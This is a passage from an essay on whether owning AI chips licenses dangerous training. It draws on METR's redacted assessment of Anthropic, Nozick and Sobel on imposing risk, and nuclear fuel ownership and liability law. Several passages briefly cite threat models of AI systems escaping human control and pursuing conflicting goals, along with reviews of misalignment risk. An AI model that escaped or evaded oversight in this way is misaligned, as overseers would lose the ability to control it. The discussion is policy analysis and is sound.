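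According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot see it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the analysis of bottlenecks was missing. That analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue, which is what a worried outsider would most want to know.

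The public still learned something from the inspection. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public statement was not shown to be false, but it was less informative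 than it could have been, and an outsider without access could not have known that.

### Whether an audit or a publication is enough

The duty that Faraci and Jaworski describe falls on the owner, and Patricia can satisfy it by climbing up to look at the boulder herself. Nothing in their argument directly gives the walker a right to come onto her land. An AI company could therefore say that it inspects its own models and that the duty requires nothing more.

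This reply is weaker if the duty is to replace the safeguard that ownership removed. The word of an owner who stands to lose a great deal by finding a problem is of little use to people who could once have looked for themselves. Anthropic seems to accept some of this. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

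But access of this kind depends on the owner's consent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an earlier document for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. In September, however, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The force field matters most when a qualified inspector asks to look and the owner may refuse. Some American states now require developers to disclose information, but an inspection that the owner can refuse does not show that she is meeting an obligation to anyone.

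Even a perfect audit would fulfil only half of the duty, because METR can tell people that a system is dangerous, but only the owner can stop it.

John could protect people by putting up a sign at the lake, because they could drink elsewhere, but nobody can avoid a dangerous model by reading about it. The case for publication is that it lets other experts join the inspection. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in her own name, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so outsiders need the evidence as well as the verdict, both to form their own views and to tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. She accepts that redactions will prevent complete transparency.

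Her point raises a problem for any appeal to audits, because models differ from boulders. Patricia knows what a firmly rooted boulder looks like, so a second person can check her work and confirm it. If experts do not agree on what a safe model looks like, an auditor's approval is one more judgment, and its value depends on reasons that readers may not be able to see.

A British parliamentary committee recently sought a middle course between publication and a private audit by asking Anthropic for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026. White called the missing material highly commercially sensitive, repeated that it could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case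 against publishing the report but denied that this was a reason not to show it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne has the stronger argument about the stated reason. Worry about what competitors would learn is a reason to choose readers carefully, but a committee of legislators is not a competitor, since it does not train models. The remaining concern is that the committee might leak what it reads.

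### Where secrecy is part of making safe

We should take that chance seriously, because a model differs from a boulder in this respect. Publishing a boulder's dimensions doesn't make it more likely to fall. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the model can help someone build a weapon, keeping the weights secret is one way to make it safe. The vial of flu virus is a closer comparison, because we want inspectors in the laboratory but don't want the laboratory to hand out samples.

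Inspectors can become a route for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that it had two security incidents that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

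This does not justify every redaction. Publishing figures on the pace of research would not let anyone run a model. But Anthropic's reason for withholding them is not purely selfish, because if rapid progress is dangerous, helping rivals progress faster may endanger the public too. The same secrecy also protects the company's market position, and the company decides what to withhold. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted text serves each purpose.

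Stolen weights are also a problem for the distinction between external and internal harms. Suppose a thief copies a model and uses it to attack a hospital. The harm required a violation of the company's rights, so it seems to be internal, and Faraci and Jaworski would then have to excuse the company. That is hard to accept if the company guarded the weights poorly. Their account seemed right about the man who juggles with the bomb because he brought the injury on himself, but the patients did not trespass. A better test would be whether the *victim* was the trespasser. Under that test, a developer must guard its weights as well as examine them, which fits Faraci and Jaworski's remark that a flu virus requires special care.

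How far this duty restricts training is a separate question, because Faraci and Jaworski assume in John's case that he was permitted to create the danger, and the earlier talk also begins from permissible activities. Their argument covers how an owner must look after a dangerous thing, but not whether she may make one. When nobody knows how to make the thing safe, however, the duty to look after it bears on whether she may make it. If Patricia could not secure a boulder, we would not let her haul it to the edge of the cliff and then plead that she had done her best to steady it. Likewise, a company that expects to be unable to control a model can still avoid the danger by not training it.

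## An uninsured car: whether creating a risk is a harmful use

A company that expects to lose control of a model should not train it, but most developers expect things to go well. They accept that a training run might end in disaster, but they think the chance is small and want to go ahead. If things do go well, nobody suffers, and it is hard to say what harmful use they made of their chips.

Of Honoré's examples of harmful use, only the uninsured driver helps here. If a man who drives uninsured for forty years without causing any damage still breaks a condition of his ownership every time he drives, then some uses must count as harmful even when they cause no harm, and we need to know which uses those are.

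We could call a use harmful only if it harms someone (the injury reading). This fits the case of the building that collapses onto the plot next door, but it means Honoré was wrong about insurance, since the uninsured driver breaks no condition until he hits somebody. It is also useless to a regulator who wants to stop a training run, because she would have to wait for a disaster to know whether the run was harmful.

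On the danger reading, a use is harmful if it is likely enough to harm someone. This covers a man who drives home drunk, even if he arrives safely, but not a man who drives home uninsured. Letting his insurance lapse doesn't make his car less safe, and he may even drive more carefully now that he would have to pay for an accident himself.

Lack of insurance matters only after a crash, when there may be no money to pay the victim. This suggests a solvency reading, on which a use is harmful if the owner could not pay for the harm it might do. Of the three readings, only this one explains why insurance matters. But it is incomplete, since it would allow a billionaire to drive drunk as long as he paid for everyone he hit. Most legal systems forbid both drunk and uninsured driving.

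The choice of reading matters a great deal to the director who wants to train what he likes on his own chips. On the injury reading, his training run is not a harmful use until it injures someone. On the danger reading, the answer depends on how likely the run is to cause harm, and on the solvency reading, it depends on whether his company could pay for that harm.

### Nozick on paying afterwards

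Nozick considered a similar driver in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asked whether someone violates other people's rights by doing something risky without the money or insurance to cover the damage. If so, a huge number of ordinary acts are wrong, and a society that banned them all would not be very free. Otherwise, some people have to bear losses that result from other people's freedom.

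Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary around his body and belongings, which others may not ordinarily cross without his consent. Stabbing him certainly crosses it, but a risky act only might, so we need to know how small the chance of crossing must be for the act not to violate his rights.

The most promising idea is to set a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A small chance of death could then violate your rights even though the same chance of a bruise would not. The obvious limit is the harm done by the mildest act that definitely violates a right. In the natural rights tradition, even stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If I expose your $10,000 car to a one-in-a-million chance of destruction, your expected loss is a penny, so apparently I have wronged you just as a penny thief would. A higher limit would avoid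 this result, but the theory of natural rights gives no reason to adopt one. Nozick conceded that someone might find a principled line by considering features of risky acts other than their probability, but he knew of no satisfactory theory that did so.

If we can't say how much risk is too much, we might let people take whatever risks they like, provided they pay for any damage. The director would welcome this policy, because he could defend himself by promising to compensate anyone his model hurts. We can call this the "harm and compensate" defense.

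One of Nozick's objections to a general rule that lets people cross a boundary without consent if they pay compensation is that the person crossing gets all the gain. Suppose you would pay up to $1,000 to cross my boundary, and I would accept anything over $100. If you have to ask me first, we will settle somewhere in between. If you may cross first and then pay just enough to leave me no worse off, I get $100 and you keep the other $900.

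Another objection concerns fear. If you hear that a man slipped outside someone's house, broke his arm and collected $2,000, you may think him lucky. But if a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. A rule that lets people break arms for a fee would frighten nearly everyone but compensate only those whose arms were broken.

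Finally, money can't repair some injuries, and some people who cause injuries can't afford to compensate their victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a legal distinction here. A liability rule lets others cross your boundary if they compensate you, while a property rule requires them to get your consent first. In this chapter, Nozick seems to protect rights only with a liability rule. But if compensation is impossible, as it is for the dead, nobody can meet that rule's condition, so in practice a property rule protects the victim. The encyclopedia rightly notes that protecting rights only with a liability rule fits badly with the rest of the book, where Nozick says that people may not be used without their consent, however well they are paid.

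He did not want to forbid every risk that people have not agreed to, either. Often nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, and under such a ban even a careful person could be punished for an accident. He therefore considered paying everyone an act puts at risk, whether or not it harms them. This seemed fairer to him than paying only those who are hurt, but enormously expensive to administer.

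The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life. I may endanger you by driving to work, and you may do the same to me. Nozick objected mainly that children may die from other people's risks before they have had the chance to impose any of their own. Fried's arrangement still explains fairly well why we tolerate cars. It is a much weaker justification for the director's training run, because hardly anyone who bears the risk will ever be able to conduct one. He may reply that they will benefit from the model instead. Some of them will, but that benefit doesn't give them the freedom to impose the same risk in return, and people who never use the model would bear the risk too.

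### What a person barred from a risk can claim

A ban on risky acts also burdens the people it restricts. A person with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around cars, losing his license seriously disadvantages him. Nozick thought that those who forbid him to drive for the sake of their own safety must compensate him for this, for example by covering his taxi fares.

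Nozick did not think that you owe anything to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, or that residents near a factory owe anything to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very risky process that is harmless if all goes well. The manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can earn his living in other ways, whereas an epileptic who is barred from driving loses something that nearly everyone else has.

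An AI company banned from one kind of training run closely resembles the manufacturer, because it can still train other models or rent out its chips, and very few people conduct such runs. But the comparison depends on how we describe the banned activity. Nozick noticed that Russian roulette can be described as a dangerous way of having fun, and the risky process as a dangerous way of earning a living, and nearly everyone has fun and earns a living. A training run can likewise be described as a dangerous way of running a program on one's own computer. Nozick's solution was to ask whether the ban leaves someone disadvantaged compared with the normal situation. A ban that stopped small firms from doing ordinary computing might well do so, but a ban on the largest runs would leave a company with other profitable work about as well placed as anyone else.

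Even when the public owes something, it owes only enough to remove the disadvantage. Nozick denied that a person who endangers others may charge whatever they would pay him to stop, because they would be no worse off if he didn't exist. A company therefore can't claim a share of the value people place on staying alive.

Critics have objected that the public either has a right to forbid the act, and owes nothing, or has no such right and should leave people alone. Nozick replied that a right to forbid can be conditional on payment. His reply is sensible, and it would suit runs of moderate danger, where banning the run without payment seems too harsh and permitting it seems too lax. But it gives no way to identify those runs, and Nozick admitted he was uncomfortable relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out.

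### When every small risk violates a right

Nozick needed a compromise because strict rights against risk lead to absurd results. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) gives the example of a driver who pulls out of his driveway and sends a few particles of exhaust into his neighbor's lungs. If she owns her lungs and won't accept any payment for their use, he may not drive. The title adds that this is not only a problem for libertarians, which seems right, since many other people believe in strong rights over their own bodies.

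Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, imagines a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If my ownership of my skin protects me from the itch as strongly as my ownership of my kidneys protects me from a thief, we would have to shut down much of the world's economy. In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel traces this result to the assumptions that no harm is too small to infringe a right and that every infringement needs the same huge benefit to justify it. Together they make it wrong to fly a plane over someone when the chance of it crashing on him is one in a trillion, or even to throw a stick for a dog.

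The philosopher Railton (1985) argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that theories of natural property rights in the tradition of John Locke are too strict about pollution but may be too lax about unwanted risks that never lead to any damage. One example is playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man who never finds out. Another is the director's run, if nothing goes wrong.

The director also has a good reply to opponents who say that any chance of killing people violates those people's rights, because the opponents themselves impose a small chance of death on others when they drive. They therefore need to explain why some risks are permissible and his is not.

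Michael Otsuka has suggested that self-ownership protects our bodies only against people who intentionally use us as a means. This permits pilots to fly and motorists to drive. Sobel objects that it also permits me to clear land near your house with explosives, knowing that the blast will kill you, because your death is not part of my plan.

Otsuka, Peter Vallentyne and Hillel Steiner also list possible exceptions to full self-ownership. It may not violate self-ownership to impose a very small probability of harm, a trivial harm, or a harm that nobody could reasonably foresee, or to act where the benefits to others are enormous. Sobel raises seven objections to the exception for small probabilities. For instance, it would allow the state to take people's organs by lottery, provided that each person's chance of being chosen was small enough. It would also make a tiny increase in risk matter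 enormously at the threshold and not at all below it.

Two of his objections are especially important for AI. First, a rule that considers only the risk to each person ignores how many people are exposed. If a carcinogen has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing anyone who inhales it, the danger is minor when one person inhales it, but we should expect about one death when a billion people do. Second, many companies that each keep just below the threshold can together create a serious danger, although none of them has infringed anyone's rights.

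Eric Mack argues instead that rights exist to let people lead their own lives, so they must leave people some elbow room. If the right not to inhale exhaust prevented everyone from doing almost anything, it would defeat that purpose. I find this persuasive about driveways and dogs. But it supports only the risks people need to impose to have a reasonable range of choices, and nobody needs a frontier training run to have that.

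Sobel reads Nozick as relying on a rule of "cross and compensate", under which I don't wrong you by crossing your boundary if I leave you no worse off in your own view. Polluters could pay into a common fund, and the payments for trivial risks would be small. Sobel thinks Nozick had no good reason to restrict this rule. The objection about price, for example, shows only that the person who crosses should pay more. Even unrestricted, though, the rule does not help someone who can't pay. Sobel points out that it forbids any crossing that would require more compensation than anyone could afford.

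Sobel's preferred solution is a sliding scale. A smaller or less likely harm still infringes a right, but it takes less benefit to justify. Perhaps an act must do at least twenty times as much good as harm. That would let you borrow someone's tennis racket without asking in order to save a life, but not take their kidney. Sobel admits that no single multiplier will match all our judgments. Measuring the harm is also a problem. If we use the owner's own preferences, people who don't much mind an intrusion get little protection from it, but if we use some other standard, we may no longer be respecting *their* ownership of themselves.

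Despite these problems, a sliding scale seems much more plausible than a fixed threshold or a ban on all risks. It also lets the director defend his run by pointing to the diseases that his model will cure, and opponents can't dismiss this as irrelevant. But this defense no longer relies on his ownership of the chips, since the cures would be worth as much if he had trained the model on someone else's.

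### Separating the risk from the harm

Bundle theorists can deal with uninsured cars more easily because they can separate two things that the word "harmful" covers. In *Property and Half-Torts*, Fennell (2007) notes that scholars of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, commonly divide a wrong into the risky activity and the harmful outcome. She complains that nearly all property scholars have ignored this division, even when they discuss an "entitlement to pollute".

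An owner can have a liberty to create a risk and also a liability to pay for any harm that results. A legislature can remove the liberty and leave the liability, or make the liberty conditional on insurance. Until Parliament made motor insurance compulsory in Britain in 1930, car owners had a liberty to drive uninsured. Honoré's example was therefore true of English law when he wrote, but not before 1930.

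The director's bundle likewise depends on the risk and liability rules that apply to his training run. This doesn't help a legislator decide whether to change those rules. For that, she will need to know how dangerous training is.

### Danger before release

The director may deny that training resembles driving. He will say that a training run produces only a file of numbers, which harms nobody until someone uses it. On this view, the law should regulate the release of models and leave the chips alone.

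A model can do harm in several ways before its release. During some stages of training, it writes and runs programs on real machines, and developers score the results. After training, the developer can use the model internally, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this can make the next, more dangerous model arrive sooner. Thieves can also steal the weights as soon as they exist.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for the ability to restrict the development of dangerous AI as well as its deployment. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems far more capable than people pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They consider this the default outcome if anyone builds such systems soon, because developers have little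 understanding of how the systems work and no reliable way to steer them. They also consider securing model weights and secret training methods an unsolved problem.

Another danger they discuss could arise before a model is finished. A country that fears a rival's AI project may sabotage it, and sabotage could escalate into war. Some training runs do create this risk, but it would be hard to call them a harmful use of the chips, because the attacking country would be doing the harm.

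Barnett and Scher favor an eventual worldwide halt to the most advanced AI work, though they acknowledge that it would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. In the meantime, they want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping. They think even people who doubt the need for a halt should want to be able to carry one out. It is reasonable to distinguish wanting a halt from wanting the ability to halt, but building the switch would require a lot of monitoring that some owners would object to.

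Other people who have studied the risks closely are less alarmed, at least about present models. METR estimated that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. This doesn't contradict Barnett and Scher, whose warning is mainly about much more capable systems. But we can't tell from either judgment how dangerous the director's next run is. The next model could be riskier than the last, particularly when progress is accelerating, and a forecast that the whole field is heading for disaster doesn't show that this particular run is dangerous.

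Numerical estimates of the risk are also scarce. Barnett and Scher call the chance of extinction on the present course unacceptably high, and compare policies by grading each risk as low, medium or high. These judgments are meaningful, but an insurer could not use them to set a premium, and a court could not use them to decide whether a company could pay for the harm it might cause.

### An illustration: one chance in a thousand of a million deaths

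Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has a 0.1 percent chance of killing one million people, and that we value each life at $10 million. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or $10 billion. If the disaster happens, the actual loss is $10 trillion.

Suppose also that the company is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. The director offers the "harm and compensate" defense and adds that his company could pay the expected $10 billion loss many times over.

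But he will owe either nothing or $10 trillion, never $10 billion. If he owes $10 trillion, selling the entire company would raise $1.75 million per victim, or 17.5 cents for every dollar of loss, assuming that investors would pay the full first-day price for a company that had just killed a million people. The victims could not be compensated, so the payments would go to their relatives.

The company's inability to pay also distorts its decision to go ahead. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is 0.1 percent of $1.75 trillion, or $1.75 billion. If it expects to earn $5 billion from the run, the run looks profitable to it, even though the expected loss to other people is $10 billion. The remaining $8.25 billion of that loss falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

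The director could do better by offering to pay for the risk instead of the harm. If the danger is spread evenly over eight billion people, each faces a one-in-eight-million chance of death, which comes to $1.25 each at $10 million per life. The company can afford this. It also uses the $10 million figure more sensibly, because economists usually derive such figures from what people accept in return for small risks, and hardly anyone would sell his life for $10 million.

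Nozick suggested that people could pool such payments and use them to compensate whoever is harmed. That works for cars because crashes are frequent and mostly independent, so the many drivers who don't crash pay for the few who do. Here, a single disaster would harm a million people at once. The pool would hold $10 billion, or $10,000 per victim. Collecting enough to compensate the victims of one disaster would take a thousand such runs without a disaster. The director would also be buying the right to impose the risk, at a price he had set, from people who had no chance to refuse.

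The next table shows how the sums change with the probability, if everything else stays the same.

| Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected loss | Company's expected payment, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | $10,000 | $1,750 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $10 million | $1.75 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $1.75 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $175 billion |

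The company covers the same 17.5 percent of the expected loss in every row. Lowering the probability never makes the company able to pay, but it makes that inability matter less. Taken strictly, the solvency reading would forbid even the one-in-a-billion run, whose expected loss is less than the price of many used cars. This can't be right, because almost anything a person of modest means does could, with very bad luck, cause more damage than he could pay for. The injury reading is hardly better, because it treats all four runs alike until somebody dies.

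The danger reading sensibly permits the one-in-a-billion run and forbids the one-in-ten run, but it is less clear about the one-in-a-thousand run. That run is not "likely" to harm anyone in the ordinary sense, yet its expected toll is a thousand deaths. If we apply Sobel's suggested multiplier of twenty, it would have to do $200 billion worth of good, and the one-in-ten run $20 trillion. A model that cured a common disease might conceivably meet the lower figure, though the company has an interest in overestimating the benefits.

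On the most plausible reading of Honoré's condition, the less an owner could do to repair a harm, the lower the probability at which risking it becomes a harmful use. This explains why a sober driver may use the road with insurance but not without it, even though he is equally likely to crash either way. It also explains why the drunk billionaire may not drive, because he is too likely to kill someone for his money to excuse the risk. On this reading, the director's run is a good candidate for a harmful use if its chance of causing harm is one in a thousand, but not if it is one in a billion.

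Nozick would be right to complain that this still doesn't settle exactly where the line falls. Someone has to choose a threshold, and someone has to estimate how close a given run comes to it. The owner is badly placed to do either, because he keeps the profits if he is right and most of the loss falls on other people if he is wrong. Compulsory insurance helps with cars partly because the insurer estimates the risk and loses money if its estimate is too low. But no private insurer could pay out $10 trillion. Legislatures have already faced this problem, on a smaller scale, with nuclear reactors.

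## Reactor fuel: private ownership without a free right of use

In its first law on nuclear material, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress banned private ownership of "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, rather than restricting how owners could use it. The Act gave title to the new Atomic Energy Commission and promised just compensation to anyone who already owned some. Ordinary uranium could remain private property, although people generally needed a license to sell it once it had been mined.

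Private parties could still hold fissionable material with permission. The Commission could distribute it to researchers, doctors and license holders, in amounts too small for a bomb. It had to take the material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material in a way their application had not disclosed.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors and run them for profit, under licenses lasting up to forty years, and allowed the Commission to supply them with fuel. Congress renamed the material "special nuclear material", but the United States kept title to all of it, even to plutonium that a private reactor produced. A company therefore in effect rented its fuel. It paid for the use and paid extra for whatever the reactor consumed, though it also received a "fair price" for any plutonium it made.

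Congress ended compulsory government ownership in *Public Law 88-489* (1964), the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said the requirement no longer suited a growing civilian industry and that the government would keep controlling the material. Congress also phased out leasing. After 1970 the Commission could supply power companies only by sale, and it had to end their remaining leases by mid-1973.

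### What came with title

The table shows who held each of Honoré's eleven incidents of ownership over the fuel under the three statutes.

| Incident | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Private parties, with permission | Companies, with a license | Companies, with a license |
| Use | As disclosed to the Commission | As the license allows | As the license allows |
| Management | Government | Government | Owner, but only among licensed users |
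| Income | Government | Companies sell the power but pay to use the fuel | Companies, with no fee on fuel they own |
| Capital | Government | Government; companies pay for what they consume | Owner, within the license |
| Security | Commission may recall material | Commission may recapture it in an emergency | Commission may take it, but must pay |
| Transmissibility | None | None | Owner may sell to licensed buyers |
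| Absence of term | None | None | Title has no end date, though licenses do |
| Prohibition of harmful use | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Liability to execution | None | Creditors may have a claim on the reactor | Creditors may have a claim on the fuel too |
| Residuary character | Government | Government | Owner |

Most of the incidents of ownership passed to private companies in 1964, but no private company has ever had the liberty to use the fuel as it pleases. Congress kept its 1954 condition that a license confers no right to the material except as the license defines it, and the condition is still in *42 USC 2073*. In 1964 Congress also added owning the material to the activities that require a license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now issues the licenses, requires one of anyone who takes title to the material, possesses it or uses it.

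In Hohfeld's terms, the companies gained claims and powers but no new liberties. A utility that owns its fuel can complain of theft as an owner, and it can sell the fuel to another licensed company. But it has to apply for permission to try the fuel in an experimental reactor, just as it did when the government owned the fuel. The statutes compensate people whose material the government takes, but not a company that cannot get a license for the use it wants.

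Exclusion theorists can easily accept this as ownership, since they never thought that owning a thing gave someone the freedom to use it. A bundle theorist would say that the utility holds a rather thin bundle of rights. A defender of full liberal ownership has to say that the utility is not a full owner, which seems fair. Epstein would worry that if the state decides every use, the owner has little left worth having. Yet title to fuel was evidently worth something, because Johnson described the law as meeting the desires of private enterprise. An owner could sell the fuel, borrow against it and keep whatever was left at the end.

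Honoré remarked that a legal system may forbid the use of certain things, or keep them out of private ownership, and still recognize ownership. The United States kept reactor fuel out of private ownership in 1946, and since 1964 it has allowed private ownership without a free right of use, which is close to forbidding use. Americans continued to own other things throughout. So the director of an AI company can't argue that the law abandons private property if it doesn't let him choose how to use his chips. But Honoré's remark applies to exceptions. If a legislature treated cars, houses and umbrellas as it treats plutonium, we would doubt that the country still had ownership in the ordinary sense, so anyone who wants to add chips to the exceptions needs to give a reason.

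Licensing also goes well beyond Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, which leaves an owner free to do anything harmless. A utility that ran a safe reactor without a license would still break the law. Reactor fuel is therefore a poor example of the ninth incident, but it supports a more modest conclusion. If a company can own something without being free to choose any of its uses, it can also own a chip without being free to use it for one dangerous kind of training.

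### Insurance for an accident nobody could pay for

A license makes an accident less likely, but someone still has to pay if one happens. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a small part of what a bad reactor accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors that might bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, a reactor's owner originally bought a limited amount of private insurance, the federal government covered further damage up to a total of $560 million, and the owner was not liable for damage beyond that total.

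Since then the industry has largely taken over the government's share. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the owners' contributions total up to $15.5 billion, and a possible 5 percent surcharge on the contributions raises this to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides whether the victims get more.

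The first layer is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second layer would take nearly seven years to collect in full, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Neighbors can't cover the difference with their own insurance, since all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

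So far the first layer has always been enough. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be limited to $47.8 billion, which leaves over $42 billion for Congress or the victims to bear.

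People living near two nuclear plants under construction in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977, summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter), a federal district judge ruled for them, holding that the cap let an accident destroy people's property without compensation and irrationally placed the cost on a few citizens. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed the next year. It reasoned that victims were giving up very little, because a utility's resources "might well be exhausted at an early stage", whereas the Act assured them of a fund and of Congress's commitment to take further action.

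The Court's comparison assumes that the plants will run. On that assumption its reasoning is sound, because a right to sue a bankrupt company for $90 billion is worth much less than $90 billion. But the neighbors would have been safer still if nobody had built the plants, and the company's inability to pay for the worst case is a reason to consider that option too.

Price-Anderson shows that American law does not treat inability to pay as enough reason to forbid a use. If it did, there would be no nuclear power industry. Congress let owners take a risk they could not cover, on condition that they carried as much insurance as they could buy and that a public body first judged each reactor safe enough to run. Critics call the cap on liability an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. They seem to be right, but Congress could at least decide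 on the public's behalf whether the subsidy was worthwhile. The director who offers to pay for whatever harm his training run does is asking to make that decision for the public himself.

He would also need a much bigger fund. In the earlier illustration, a disaster that killed a million people caused a loss of $10 trillion. The whole nuclear pool would cover about 0.16 percent of that loss.

### The nuclear model for AI liability

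Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI models, covering events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, and the law would cap its liability and require it to carry insurance. Trout argued that a cap barely weakens a developer's incentive to take care, since bankruptcy already limits what it can be made to pay. With insurance and a cap well above the developer's own means, victims could collect more than they otherwise would.

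He suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. He counted this against a higher cap, which is reasonable if the activity is worth its risks. But if a training run is likely to do more harm than good, we should want developers to do less of it.

Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and plant owners also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and its regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Owners police one another partly because an accident at one plant damages public trust in all of them. The shared second layer of insurance also gives them a financial reason.

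Other scholars doubt that insurers make good regulators. They point to insurers who underpriced risks to win customers, or who taught their clients to tick boxes and hide information. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw discouraging lessons for AI from cyber insurance. Trout accepts much of this criticism in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which he wrote after joining a company that insures AI. He now thinks that insurance will make frontier developers much safer only if the government intervenes, preferably by requiring them to insure against catastrophes through a single specialized insurer that they jointly own.

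*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI and answers two critics. Kapoor objected that nuclear weapons involve centralized control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, while AI involves none of these. The paper replies that it is comparing AI with power stations, which answers the objection about weapons but not the one about physical limits. Baum observed that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear than those of a nuclear accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises a related practical difficulty, that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

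Baum's objection seems to me the most serious. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from either, but they could model how accidents happen because engineers know how a reactor core overheats and what escapes when it does. Nobody can yet give a comparable account of how a training run could lead to a million deaths.

### Chips, centrifuges and weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium, by tracking them and keeping them away from dangerous people. One of its reasons is that more computation produces a more capable model, much as more fissile material can produce a bigger explosion. This is true but incomplete, because people can also use large amounts of computation to forecast the weather.

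*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a better match by comparing chips, which process data, to centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and data centers to enrichment plants. In 1946 Congress also forbade private ownership of plants that made fissionable material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A rule that applied only to data centers above a certain size would work in much the same way.

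If chips are like centrifuges, a model's weights are like enriched uranium. The second comparison fails badly because an enrichment plant has to process more uranium for every additional bomb, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights once a developer releases them. A law modeled on the fuel statutes would therefore have to mainly regulate the chips, before the weights exist.

AI chips are easy to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that, like nuclear material, they are expensive and come from few suppliers. Diverted chips are harder to find than diverted nuclear material because they give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

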